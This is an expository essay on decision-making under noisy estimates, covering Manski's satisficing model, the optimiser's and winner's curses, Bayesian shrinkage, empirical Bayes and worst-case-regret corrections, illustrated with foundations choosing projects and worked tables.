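In Manski's model, a person can take an arbitrary option without deliberating, or find the best one at a cost K. She can also satisfice, which means learning, at a smaller cost k, whether any option reaches an aspiration level she chooses, and she can repeat this with new levels. Manski assumes that she wants to minimise her maximum regret. For each plan, she considers the furthest her payoff, after subtracting deliberation costs, could fall short of the best possible payoff, and she chooses the plan for which this shortfall is smallest.

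The aspiration level should be halfway between the bounds, because either answer then halves the range in which the best payoff can lie. Any other level would leave more than half the range after one of the answers. After M rounds, her maximum regret is

kM + (U − L)/2^M

Suppose an agent's payoffs lie between 0 and 100 and each round of satisficing costs 10. Three rounds reduce the range to 50, then 25, then 12.5. A fourth would remove only another 6.25, which is less than it costs, so she should plan on three. Her maximum regret is then 30 + 12.5 = 42.5. If she could find the best option for less than 42.5, she should do that instead. If a round of satisficing cost more than 50 and finding the best option cost more than 100, she should choose without deliberating.

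Hey and colleagues gave 48 people at the University of York 100 problems each. Every problem had five hidden payoffs between 1 and 100, generated by a method designed to stop anyone from assigning them probabilities. The subjects knew the bounds and both costs, and could test as many aspiration levels as they liked. Those who stopped after a successful test received the lowest payoff at or above the highest level they had confirmed, minus their costs. Those who never deliberated received the lowest of the five payoffs. One group faced four pairs of costs, 25 times each, while the other faced a new pair in every problem.

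The subjects followed Manski's theory in 56% of their 4,800 choices between the three strategies. They chose without deliberating in half of all problems, although under the theory they should have done so in only 17.5%. When they should have paid to find the best payoff, they did so less than 10% of the time. When they should have satisficed, they used the predicted number of rounds only 14% of the time, and usually stopped too early. Their aspiration levels were closer to the theory. These were near the midpoint of the range, but gave somewhat more weight to the upper bound than to the lower.

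With these departures from the theory, the subjects earned an average of 31.8 units per problem, more than the 24.3 they would have earned by following it. Hey and colleagues suggest that some subjects were maximising expected utility but wrongly assumed that all payoffs were equally likely. *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion* (2019) reanalyses the aspiration levels on those assumptions.

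The payment scheme may have encouraged this behaviour. The subjects earned their average income over all 100 problems, which rewards good results on average, whereas Manski's rule guards against the worst case in each problem. His theory also assumes that people stick to a plan made at the start, but the subjects could change their plans after every answer. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people minimise maximum regret. It better supports Simon's idea that people adjust their aspiration levels to what they have learned.

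### Where estimation error enters the argument

The searcher with a threshold of 0.8 learned an option's exact value by examining it, and the subjects in York got a correct answer whenever they tested a level. The argument against satisficing also begins with an agent who has already judged A better than B, as she can in Tucker's transparent situations.

The foundation in the standard model has only estimates, and giving a project a higher estimate is not the same as judging it to be better. Suppose two projects have estimates of 1.8 and 1.6. Their posterior means are 0.9 and 0.8, but each true value could easily be 0.7 higher or lower than that. The first project has only about a 54% chance of being better, so if the foundation funds the second, there is about a 46% chance that it has chosen the better project.

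Noise therefore casts doubt on the argument's first premise, even if there are no countervailing reasons. A maximiser can restate the premise in terms of expected value and say that the foundation should still expect 0.1 more from the first project, which is a reason to fund it. This reply works only if the posterior means are in the same order as the estimates.

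## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

When all the estimates are equally noisy, as in the standard model, the project with the highest estimate is still the foundation's best choice. But the optimiser's curse is large. The highest of the ten estimates averages 2.18, while the project it belongs to is worth only 1.09 on average.

Smith and Winkler, who named the curse, describe it in terms of "postdecision surprise", a phrase from a 1984 paper by Harrison and March. The surprise is the difference between how a chosen option turns out and its estimate. Over many decisions the luck of single outcomes averages out, leaving the expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the estimates of the chosen options exceed their true values.

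If the foundation picked a project at random, its expected disappointment would be zero, because the noise is unbiased. If it picks the project with the highest estimate, it should expect some disappointment, because an overestimated project is more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal true value. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one unit. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision-maker then overestimates her choice by one unit. She underestimates it only when both estimates are too low (a 25% chance). On average she overestimates it by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 units.

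### The proof

The general result takes three steps. M is again the true value of the best option, and the averages are over all possible errors, with the true values fixed.

1. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate of any particular option. Its average is therefore at least as high as the average estimate of any one option, including the option whose average estimate is highest.
2. With unbiased noise, each option's estimate averages its true value. The highest of these averages is therefore M.
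3. No option is worth more than the best one, so the true value of the chosen option is at most M.

Together, the steps give

average highest estimate ≥ M ≥ average true value of the chosen option

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the same result in two lines of algebra. The proof works for any shape of noise distribution, and the errors don't have to be independent or equally large. If the decision-maker always picks the truly best option, the expected disappointment is zero, because the choice then doesn't favour overestimated options.

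The two inequalities also split the disappointment into the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds M and the regret, which is the amount by which the chosen option falls short of M. In the standard model M averages 1.54, so the first part averages 2.18 − 1.54 = 0.64 and the regret averages 1.54 − 1.09 = 0.45. When the noise is unbiased, average regret therefore can't exceed expected disappointment, but it can be much smaller.

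### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options that are all truly worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. All three estimates fall below 0 only one time in eight, so the decision-maker overestimates the value of her choice seven times out of eight. The average overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so if that were $200,000, the winning estimate would be $170,000 too high on average.

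The more options there are, the more likely it is that at least one estimate is far too high. The table extends the example to larger numbers of options, all still with a true value of 0.

| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The disappointment grows more and more slowly as the number of options rises, because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. Going from three options to ten adds 0.69, and going from ten to a hundred adds another 0.97.

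The foundation's ten projects give a smaller disappointment than the 1.54 in the table, because their true values differ and a high estimate is partly deserved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of systems that use a language model to propose several changes and then keep the one that tests best, gives a formula that covers both cases. If no error is common to all the options, the expected disappointment is

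(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, κ is the figure from the table for the number of options, and h² is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences in value. In the standard model, half the variance comes from real differences and σ is √2, or about 1.41. The disappointment is therefore 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.54, or 1.09. If all the options are equally good, h² is zero and the formula gives the figures in the table.

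Errors that the options share make the disappointment smaller. Smith and Winkler mention a study of several ways to develop an oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is wrong, every option's value is wrong in the same direction, and choosing among them does not select for the error. In their example with two options, perfectly correlated errors would make both estimates too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment would be zero. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions would make the disappointment larger.

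### Disappointment and wrong choices

Smith and Winkler also considered options that differ in true value. They gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and kept the errors' standard deviation at 1. The disappointment figures first printed for this example were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation, which a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct figures, which are much larger. When Δ is 1, for instance, the disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally printed. The wrong figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

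The next table gives the corrected figures, with average regret worked out from the same assumptions.

| Gap between options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the gap grows, but regret first rises and then falls. When the options are equally good, the decision-maker can't make a bad choice, although this is where her estimate is furthest off. (The 0.33 in the first row comes from counting one of three identical options as the right one.) At a gap of 1 she picks a worse option about a quarter of the time. At a gap of 3 a mistake would lose her more value, but she hardly ever makes one.

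Disappointment is therefore a different harm from choosing the wrong option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret depends only on which option the decision-maker picks, not on its estimate. The foundation overestimates its chosen project by 1.09 on average, yet naive maximising still gets it 1.09 of the 1.54 units of value it could get with perfect information. Choosing a project at random would remove the disappointment but yield an average value of zero.

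The inflated estimate can still do damage if the foundation uses it for anything other than ranking the ten projects. The foundation might promise its donors results that it can't deliver, or set a budget that is too small. It might also use the estimate to decide whether to fund any of the ten at all. Suppose it could instead give the money to a programme known to be worth 1.5. If the best of the ten estimates is 2.18, the foundation will fund that project, expecting to gain 0.68 over the programme, when on average it will lose 0.41. It makes the wrong choice because it compares an exact value with the highest of ten noisy estimates.

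The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), counts biased selection as a second effect of the curse, alongside overestimation of the winner. It arises when some estimates are noisier than others. If all the estimates are equally noisy and every option has the same prior, a Bayesian correction lowers the winning estimate but doesn't change the ranking. Smith and Winkler also suggest that executives who are repeatedly disappointed may come to distrust the analysis. Satisficers can't assume they avoid these problems, because a rule that accepts options for having high enough estimates also tends to favour overestimated options.

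### The winner's curse

Oil companies had met a similar problem decades earlier. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, claimed that the industry had earned unexpectedly low returns on the offshore leases it won at auction. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their company had won everything it bid on in one sale, which strained its budget for years, and had asked them to prevent a repeat. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) quotes their explanation that the highest bidder tends to be one that has overvalued the tract. If so, a company's estimates can be right on average for all the tracts it bids on but too high for those it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* supports this hypothesis with a mathematical model.

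Suppose ten companies each estimate the value of a tract that is worth $10 million, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $2 million. The highest estimate will average about $13.1 million. If every company bids its own estimate, the winner will lose $3.1 million on average. Thaler (1988) recommends a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid is usually well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid is usually above that value, so the teacher makes a profit.

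The arithmetic is the same as for the optimiser's curse, but in the auction several bidders estimate the value of one thing, while the foundation estimates the values of ten. The bidder's overestimate also costs it money directly, because the bidder pays a price based on that estimate. Whether experienced bidders make this mistake is less certain than the mathematics, and *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* reports that economists have often hotly debated whether the effect exists.

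### False promises from data-driven policies

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) explains in a blog post why errors do not cancel out in a plan made up of many small choices. Suppose a clinic chooses between two treatments for each of a hundred types of patient, using estimates with independent errors of standard deviation 1. If the clinic assigned treatments at random, the errors would largely cancel out. If it picks the treatment with the higher estimate for each type, and the two are always equally good, it overestimates the chosen treatments by 0.56 on average. The clinic's average forecast across patient types is therefore expected to be 0.56 too high, however many types there are.

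*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies policies of this kind, and uses "winner's curse" to include the optimiser's curse. Researchers often fit a model to past data, use it to find the best policy, and then use a model again to predict how much better that policy would do. To see how common this is, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* and got 875 papers, which a language model narrowed to 111 from their titles and abstracts. They read those in full and found 55 that estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement.

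Of the 55 papers, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the policy, and 35 of these used the same model to choose it. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of these intervals accounted for the effect of optimisation. The survey covers only papers from one journal that claimed a gain in their abstracts, so it is not a representative sample of all such research. It shows that the 53 papers were exposed to the curse, but not how much the curse inflated their results.

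Bastani and colleagues measured the inflation in a simulation where the true gain was known to be zero. They modelled it on refugee placement in the United States, where agencies decide which city each person goes to. Two earlier research teams had proposed using employment predictions to make these decisions, and estimated that employment would rise by 22% to 75%. The simulation had artificial refugees with realistic ages, nationalities and education levels, and 43 locations with limited places. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a location score, so some people and some locations did better than others, but nobody was especially suited to any location. As long as every location was full, no way of matching people to locations could change the expected employment rate.

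In each test they trained a prediction model on data from 33,000 past refugees and used it to find the best placement for 1,000 new ones. They repeated the evaluation 250 times. The method that one of the earlier teams had used produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, all of them spurious because every placement was equally good. This is Smith and Winkler's case of equal true values on a much larger scale. The optimised placement did no harm, but nearly any reader of the results would have thought it a great success.

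The size of the false gain depended on the type of prediction model and the details of the simulation, so the 60% is not a general estimate of the bias. The results show that this kind of evaluation can produce a large estimated gain when there is none, but Bastani and colleagues stress that they do not prove the real matching policies ineffective. An alternative is to count only the refugees whose random placement matched the proposed one, and to weight them according to how likely that placement was. This gives the right answer on average, but with 43 locations too few people match for a precise answer. The team behind the 60% method has since begun work on estimates that avoid prediction models, and Bastani and colleagues call the preliminary results promising.

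Bastani and colleagues also find a cause of false gains that Smith and Winkler's proof does not cover. When noise is unbiased, a new, independent estimate of the winning option is correct on average, because its error played no part in the selection. Researchers therefore often split their data in two, choose a policy with one half and evaluate it with the other. They show that this can fail if the model has the wrong form, or if the fitting method simplifies it to keep its predictions stable, because both halves of the data then lead to the same mistake.

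Their simplest example has one treatment, given at any dose from 0 to 100. The benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 100 at a dose of 99, then drops back to 0 at a dose of 100. A researcher with unlimited data from a randomised trial fits a straight line through zero. The line is typically wrong by only about 6 points over the whole range, but it keeps rising past 99, so the researcher chooses a dose of 100 and predicts a benefit of 99.5. The true benefit is 0. Repeating the trial would produce the same line and the same prediction. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a drop this sudden is unlikely in practice, but they argue that a model with many inputs has many more places where such an error could go unnoticed. Unlike the refugee placements, the choice itself is also very bad, since a dose of 99 would have produced a benefit of 100.

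## Correcting the estimates before maximising

A maximiser can counter the optimiser's curse by correcting the estimates before she compares them. Smith and Winkler recommend replacing each estimate with its posterior mean and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. This rule, corrected maximising, still picks a single best option, but it ranks options by the value the decision-maker should expect rather than the value the analysts reported.

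### The size of the correction

Suppose the true values of a group of projects follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The errors are independent of the true values and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². A project with estimate s then has the posterior mean

m + w(s − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If m is zero, the foundation multiplies each estimate by w, which is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance.

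1. Because s is the sum of v and an independent error, its variance is τ² + σ² and its covariance with v is τ².
2. Write v as ws + r, where r is whatever remains. The covariance of r with s is τ² − w(τ² + σ²), which is zero for the value of w given above.
3. Here zero covariance makes r and s independent, because both are sums of independent normal quantities. So r averages zero whatever the estimate is, and projects with an estimate of s have an average true value of ws.

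When the errors are small compared with the real differences between projects, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change. As the errors grow relative to those differences, w falls towards 0 and every estimate moves towards the prior mean. In the standard model both variances are 1, so w is one half. If the analysts have already adjusted their figures for a prior, the foundation should not correct them again.

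### Why the corrected figure does not disappoint

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction only produces new estimates with the same problem. If that were right, picking the highest of ten corrected figures would bring the curse back.

Another reader replied by quoting Smith and Winkler's answer, which depends on what the foundation knows when it chooses. The analysts' estimates are right on average for any given set of true values, but the foundation knows only the ten estimates, not the true values. Among all the cases in which it would see exactly those estimates, each project's average true value equals its posterior mean. The foundation makes the same choice in all of those cases, because it has no other information, so the project it chooses is also worth its posterior mean on average. This is true of every possible set of estimates, so the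 expected disappointment is zero.

The number of options doesn't affect the correction. With ten projects, the highest estimate averages 2.18, and the project with that estimate is worth 1.09 on average. With a hundred, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. Halving the estimate is the right correction in both cases, even though the uncorrected overestimate is larger with a hundred projects.

By the same argument, no other rule can do better on average if the prior and the noise distribution are correct. Given any ten estimates, the project with the highest posterior mean has the highest average true value. A satisficer who picks a different project can at best do equally well on average. Corrected maximising also has the lowest average regret, since the value of the best project doesn't depend on what the foundation chooses.

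### When the correction changes the choice

In the standard model, all projects share one prior and their estimates are equally noisy, so a corrected maximiser funds the same project as a naive one. When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting them can reverse the order of the projects. In the next table, projects A and B come from a group whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

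| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Standard deviation of the prior | w | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.80 | 7.2 |

A is the better choice, even though B has the higher estimate. An estimate of 9 is far outside the usual range of true values, and with errors as large as B's, luck explains most of it. C has the same estimate and the same noise as B, but it belongs to a group in which true values vary much more, so its high estimate is more likely to reflect a very good project. The correction therefore depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between projects, and is not a general penalty on uncertain options.

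A variation on the standard model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the analysts have studied five of the ten projects carefully, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and the other five roughly, with errors of standard deviation 2. The true values are drawn from the same bell curve as before, so neither group is better than the other. These are the averages:

| Rule | Value the foundation expects | Value it gets |
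|---|---|---|
| Naive maximising, all ten projects | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| Naive maximising, only the five studied carefully | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Corrected maximising, all ten projects | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Here naive maximising leads to worse choices as well as inflated expectations. The naive maximiser funds one of the five roughly studied projects 78% of the time, because large errors produce the highest estimates. She would do better to ignore those projects. The corrected maximiser funds one of them only 22% of the time, when its estimate is still the highest after correction, so she gains from having them on the list.

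Correcting the estimates can also put an option whose value is known exactly ahead of the project with the highest estimate. A foundation that could instead fund a programme known to be worth 1.5 would choose the programme after correcting the project's estimate from 2.18 to 1.09. Another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The number printed on each box is the number of coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is marked 50 and its dice have only one side, so it certainly contains 50 coins. The other nine have twenty-sided dice and are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A naive maximiser takes the box marked 60, but all nine of these boxes contain 45 coins.

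Whether the correction leads her to the right box depends on her prior. The difference between two twenty-sided dice has a standard deviation of about 8.2. If she expects boxes to contain 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, she corrects the estimate of 60 to about 49 and takes the first box. If she expects the same average but a standard deviation of 6, she corrects the estimate to slightly over 50 and takes the wrong box.

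### Estimating the prior from the options

Sometimes the estimates themselves are enough to construct a prior. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, and *Valuing Winners* applies it to Smith and Winkler's correction. The method uses the average of the estimates as the prior mean. It then takes the variance of the estimates, subtracts the variance that noise alone would produce, and attributes the remainder to real differences between the options.

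The nine noisy boxes have an average of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves only 5.0 for real differences in the number of coins. So w is 0.07, the box marked 60 has a corrected value of 49.4, and the first box is the better choice. The chooser gets this right without knowing anything about boxes of coins beforehand, though by a narrow margin.

Empirical Bayes works best with many options from the same population. *Valuing Winners* notes that the estimated prior variance is unreliable when there are only a few. Suppose there are two projects, with estimates of 1.8 and 1.0, and each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1. The gap is smaller than noise alone would typically produce, so the method treats all of it as noise and corrects both estimates to 1.4. The foundation then has no reason to prefer either project. Pulling every estimate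 towards a common average also undervalues an option that really is far better than the rest.

A hierarchical prior deals with some of these problems by treating the features of the prior as uncertain too. The analyst gives the spread of the true values its own probability distribution and uses the data to narrow it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes such a model for collections of experiments. The prior variance of each experiment's true effect combines a scale common to all the experiments with a factor specific to that one, so the correction can be weaker for some experiments than for others. Very large true effects are more likely under this prior than under a bell curve, so an estimate far from the rest keeps more of its original value. The analyst still has to choose the distribution of the experiment-specific factors.

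### The dispute over priors

These methods need a group of comparable options and a good idea of how noisy the estimates are. Christian Smith (2019), in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, argues that people choosing between charitable causes seldom have either. He spent about two and a half years at GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence about their effects, and for most of that time he was the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses.

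He accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with long records of its estimates and the measured results. But nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most philanthropic programmes, and some causes are too new to have a record. He calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for a simple solution to a hard problem, but one that requires something people don't usually have, in this case a well-grounded prior.

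Christian Smith considers two substitutes for data and finds neither satisfactory. One is to treat every possibility as equally likely. This works well enough for someone whose friend is waiting in a café one block away in an unknown direction, but badly for a charity that wants to hand out three times the tested dose of a vitamin supplement. The charity would do better to ask someone who knows about vitamins than to assume a 50% chance that the benefit rises faster than the dose and a 50% chance that it rises more slowly, because the resulting forecast would look precise despite the charity's ignorance about the larger dose.

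The other substitute is intuition. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, has argued that people should adjust high estimates using a prior that reflects everything they know, even though they can rarely do so reasonably in an explicit calculation. Christian Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can also do the calculation. He thinks Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking. Smith also tries to estimate the probability that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) in his lifetime. He first says 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. If a project's value depended entirely on that event, its expected value would be 100 times as high using the second figure as using the first.

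A defender of the correction can reply that anyone who refuses to choose a prior still assumes one implicitly. Leaving the estimates uncorrected amounts to setting w at 1 for every option, as though the true values varied so widely that the noise hardly mattered. Few people would defend that assumption if it were stated.

A rough prior can also be much better than none. Suppose the foundation with five carefully and five roughly studied projects believes that true values have a standard deviation of 1.87, nearly twice the real figure. It still gets 1.03 on average, compared with 1.12 under the correct prior and 0.80 under naive maximising. If it underestimates the variation instead, it will favour the carefully studied projects but still do better than if it ignored the other five.

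Christian Smith offers no formula, but suggests favouring opportunities that look good under several different models, such as insecticide-treated bed nets. Randomised trials, national trends in malaria deaths and evidence about each step from insecticide to saved lives all support bed nets. Favouring such opportunities is sensible, but the optimiser's curse still applies, because an option chosen for looking good under the most models is probably overestimated by some of them. His other suggestions include learning more about the subject and funding projects whose effects will soon be measurable. Both would make the estimates less noisy, and a Bayesian would agree with them.

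These replies don't fully answer his objection, because the proof that corrected figures don't disappoint assumes the right prior. If a foundation in the standard model wrongly believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2, it multiplies its estimates by 0.8 and expects 1.74 from its chosen project, but gets 1.09.

A mistake about the prior mean can do more harm when some estimates are much noisier than others. For the roughly studied projects w is 0.2, so the posterior mean is 20% estimate and 80% prior mean. If the foundation sets the prior mean one unit too high, it overvalues those projects by 0.8 and the carefully studied ones by only 0.2, so it may choose wrongly. An option's corrected value depends more on the prior when the evidence for it is weaker, and Christian Smith is mainly concerned with causes that have very weak evidence.

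Andrew Gelman's views give some support to both sides. Christian Smith quotes him as saying that probability is a mathematical concept with many real-world counterparts, none of them perfect, yet Gelman uses priors to deal with the curse. In his July 2026 blog post, Gelman recalls a 2007 paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu about plans made up of many two-way choices. They proposed two remedies, a hierarchical Bayesian model and a parametric bootstrap. In the bootstrap, the analyst fits a model to the data, simulates new estimates from it, repeats the choice on each simulated set, and sees how far the winners are overestimated.

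Gelman also says that the curse produces over-optimistic forecasts, not bad decisions. That is correct when the estimates are equally noisy and correcting them leaves the ranking unchanged, but not when some come from careful studies and others from rough ones. He points out that Smith and Winkler, unlike his own paper, dealt with options whose uncertainty differs.

### Maximising without a prior

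A decision-maker who knows how the errors are distributed can correct the estimates without a prior. Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, consider this situation common. The errors of a measuring instrument or prediction method are often well understood, while the true values depend on the particular field and are harder to describe in advance.

They judge a rule by its worst-case regret. For each possible set of true values, they average the rule's regret over all the estimation errors that might occur, and the rule's score is the highest of these averages. Any true values are allowed, however extreme, so the rule has to work tolerably well for all of them.

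By this standard, naive maximising can do very badly, even with two options and unbiased noise. Mahdian and colleagues prove this with an example containing a number that can be set as high as one likes. With one setting of that number, the foundation must choose between a programme known to be worth 0 and a project with a noisy estimate. Nine times out of ten, the estimate is exactly 1 too low. The tenth time, it is too high by at least 1 and possibly by almost 3,000, with larger errors less likely. The errors average zero because the rare large overestimates balance the common small underestimates.

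A naive maximiser funds the project when its estimate is above 0. Suppose its true value is just under 1. Nine times out of ten the estimate is then just below 0, so she turns the project down and loses nearly one unit, which makes her average regret close to 0.9. Accepting a bad project causes much less regret on average. A project with a true value of −10 gets a positive estimate only when the error exceeds 10, which happens one time in a hundred, so her average regret is 0.1.

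She can do better by balancing the two kinds of mistake. If she funds the project whenever its estimate is above −0.8, she turns down good projects only when they are worth less than 0.2. She also accepts more bad projects, but her average regret from each kind of mistake is at most 0.18. The new cut-off reduces her worst-case regret to a fifth of what it was.

Mahdian and colleagues extend this idea to any number of options. For each option, the decision-maker imagines choosing between it and something known to be worth 0, and finds the cut-off that minimises the worst-case regret. She subtracts this cut-off, called the option's offset, from the option's estimate, then chooses the option with the highest result. In the example the offset is −0.8, so she would add 0.8 to the estimate. Each offset depends only on the noise in that option's own estimate, so she doesn't need to consider how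 the errors of different options interact.

With two options, the offset rule's worst-case regret is at most 24 times the lowest that any rule could achieve. With more options, the proven limit is 57,000 times. Naive maximising has no such limit, because larger errors can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

These results are more important in theory than in practice. A guarantee of 57,000 times the optimum is too weak to be reassuring, though the rule may do much better than that. The bad case for naive maximising also requires extraordinarily large errors. In Mahdian and colleagues' family of examples, naive maximising has a hundred times the regret of the offset rule only if the largest possible error is about 10^86.

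If each option's noise is symmetric, so that an overestimate of any size is as likely as an underestimate of the same size, every offset is zero. The offset rule is then the same as naive maximising, so naive maximising also stays within 57,000 times the optimum. This is true even if some options are much noisier than others.

The offset rule would leave the estimates of A and B at 6 and 9, because their errors are symmetric, and choose B, while the corrected maximiser chooses A. They differ because the corrected maximiser believes that true values near 9 are rare. A decision-maker with no prior has no reason to believe this and has to guard against the possibility that B is worth 9. Unequal noise reverses the ranking only when combined with a belief about which values are plausible.

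Mahdian and colleagues also show that the rule with the lowest worst-case regret may involve randomising. Suppose the rival is again worth 0 and the project's error is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. An estimate of 0 could come from a project worth 1 or −1. If the decision-maker always makes the same choice at that estimate, the worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Funding the project with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at an estimate of −1 to 1 at an estimate of +1 reduces the worst-case regret to 0.25. A decision-maker with a prior gains nothing on average by randomising, because choosing the option with the higher posterior mean does at least as well on average.

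### Different corrections for different aims

Even after an option has been chosen, the best estimate to report depends on how it will be used. *Valuing Winners* compares methods for experiments in which a firm or a government tries several treatments and adopts the one with the best average result. The aim might be to forecast how the chosen treatment will perform, to estimate how good the best treatment is, or to choose the right one. The study measures average error, average squared error, and how often a 95% confidence interval contains the true value for the first two aims, and regret for the third.

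The main simulations have two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants, with 20,000 repetitions of each set-up. Cohen's d measures the gap between the treatments as the difference in their true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. The next table gives the recommended method for keeping the average error or the regret low.

| Gap between treatments (d) | Forecasting the chosen treatment | Estimating the value of the best treatment | Choosing the better treatment |
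|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

The usual method is to choose an option with one half of the data and evaluate it with the other. In cross-fitting, the analyst then swaps the halves and averages the two results. With the bootstrap, the analyst resamples the participants and measures how much the winner's result is inflated in the resampled data.

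But splitting the data is a bad way to choose. Suppose each treatment has 50 participants and d is 0.2. An analyst who uses all the data picks the worse treatment 16% of the time. If she uses only half the data to choose, this rises to 24%, and her average regret rises by half. She can avoid the extra regret by using all the data to pick the treatment and a corrected figure to forecast its results.

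A correction that gets the average right can make each forecast less reliable. *Valuing Winners* describes a firm deciding whether to replace a well-tested product with a new version. The firm needs to know whether the new version is better by enough to cover the cost of switching. Removing the bias may make the estimate so variable that the firm can't tell, and it may then reject a real improvement.

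In a simulation based on data from Optimizely, a platform for online experiments, the empirical Bayes correction performed better on average squared error, which reflects both bias and variability. Most of the simulated treatments had no effect, so pulling the estimates strongly towards their common average was usually right. But the uncorrected estimates were again better for choosing a treatment in this simulation.

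The advice to choose without correcting the estimates comes from experiments with groups of equal size, where every treatment's estimate was about equally noisy, so correction could hardly change their order. The advice doesn't apply to a foundation that has studied some projects carefully and others roughly. Such a foundation can lose a good part of the available value by choosing the project with the highest raw estimate.

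## When a higher estimate points to a worse option

So far, correcting the estimates has changed the ranking only when the foundation knew that some estimates were noisier than others. But if very large errors are common enough, correction can change the ranking even without that knowledge. The posterior mean then rises with the estimate only up to a point, beyond which a higher estimate suggests a worse project.

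### Careful and careless studies

Suppose the true values again follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analysts do 95% of their studies carefully, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 5% carelessly, with errors of standard deviation 5. Nobody can tell which studies are careless. The foundation can still work out the posterior mean for any estimate s:

1. If the study was careful, the foundation should multiply the estimate by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If it was careless, the right multiplier is 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.038.
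2. Careful estimates have a variance of 1.25 and careless ones a variance of 26. The relative weights of the two explanations are therefore A = (0.95/√1.25) × exp(−s²/2.5) for a careful study and B = (0.05/√26) × exp(−s²/52) for a careless one.
3. The chance that the study was careful is A/(A + B).
4. The posterior mean is the average of the two corrected figures, weighted by these chances.

For an estimate of 4, A is 0.00141 and B is 0.00721, so there is about a 16% chance that the study was careful. The posterior mean is 3.2 if the study was careful and 0.154 if it wasn't, so the overall posterior mean is 0.164 × 3.2 + 0.836 × 0.154, or about 0.65.

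| Estimate | Chance that the study was careful | Corrected value if careful | Corrected value if careless | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 74% | 2.4 | 0.12 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 16% | 3.2 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 4.0 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

A foundation choosing between projects with estimates of 3 and 5 should fund the one with 3. The posterior mean peaks at 1.84, for an estimate of about 2.8, and falls to 0.21 at about 5.2. It then rises again, because almost every estimate that high comes from a careless study, and among careless studies a higher estimate still suggests a slightly better project. But each extra unit adds only 1/26 to the posterior mean, so an estimate of 10 has a posterior mean of 0.38, and an estimate would have to reach about 48 to match the posterior mean at 2.8.

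The fall occurs because very high estimates are weak evidence of value. A project worth 2 is about 190 times as likely as one worth 0 to receive an estimate of 2, since a project worth 0 would receive it only through a careless study or an extraordinary error in a careful one. An estimate of 5 almost certainly comes from a careless study whether the project is worth 2 or 0, so the better project is only 1.4 times as likely to receive it.

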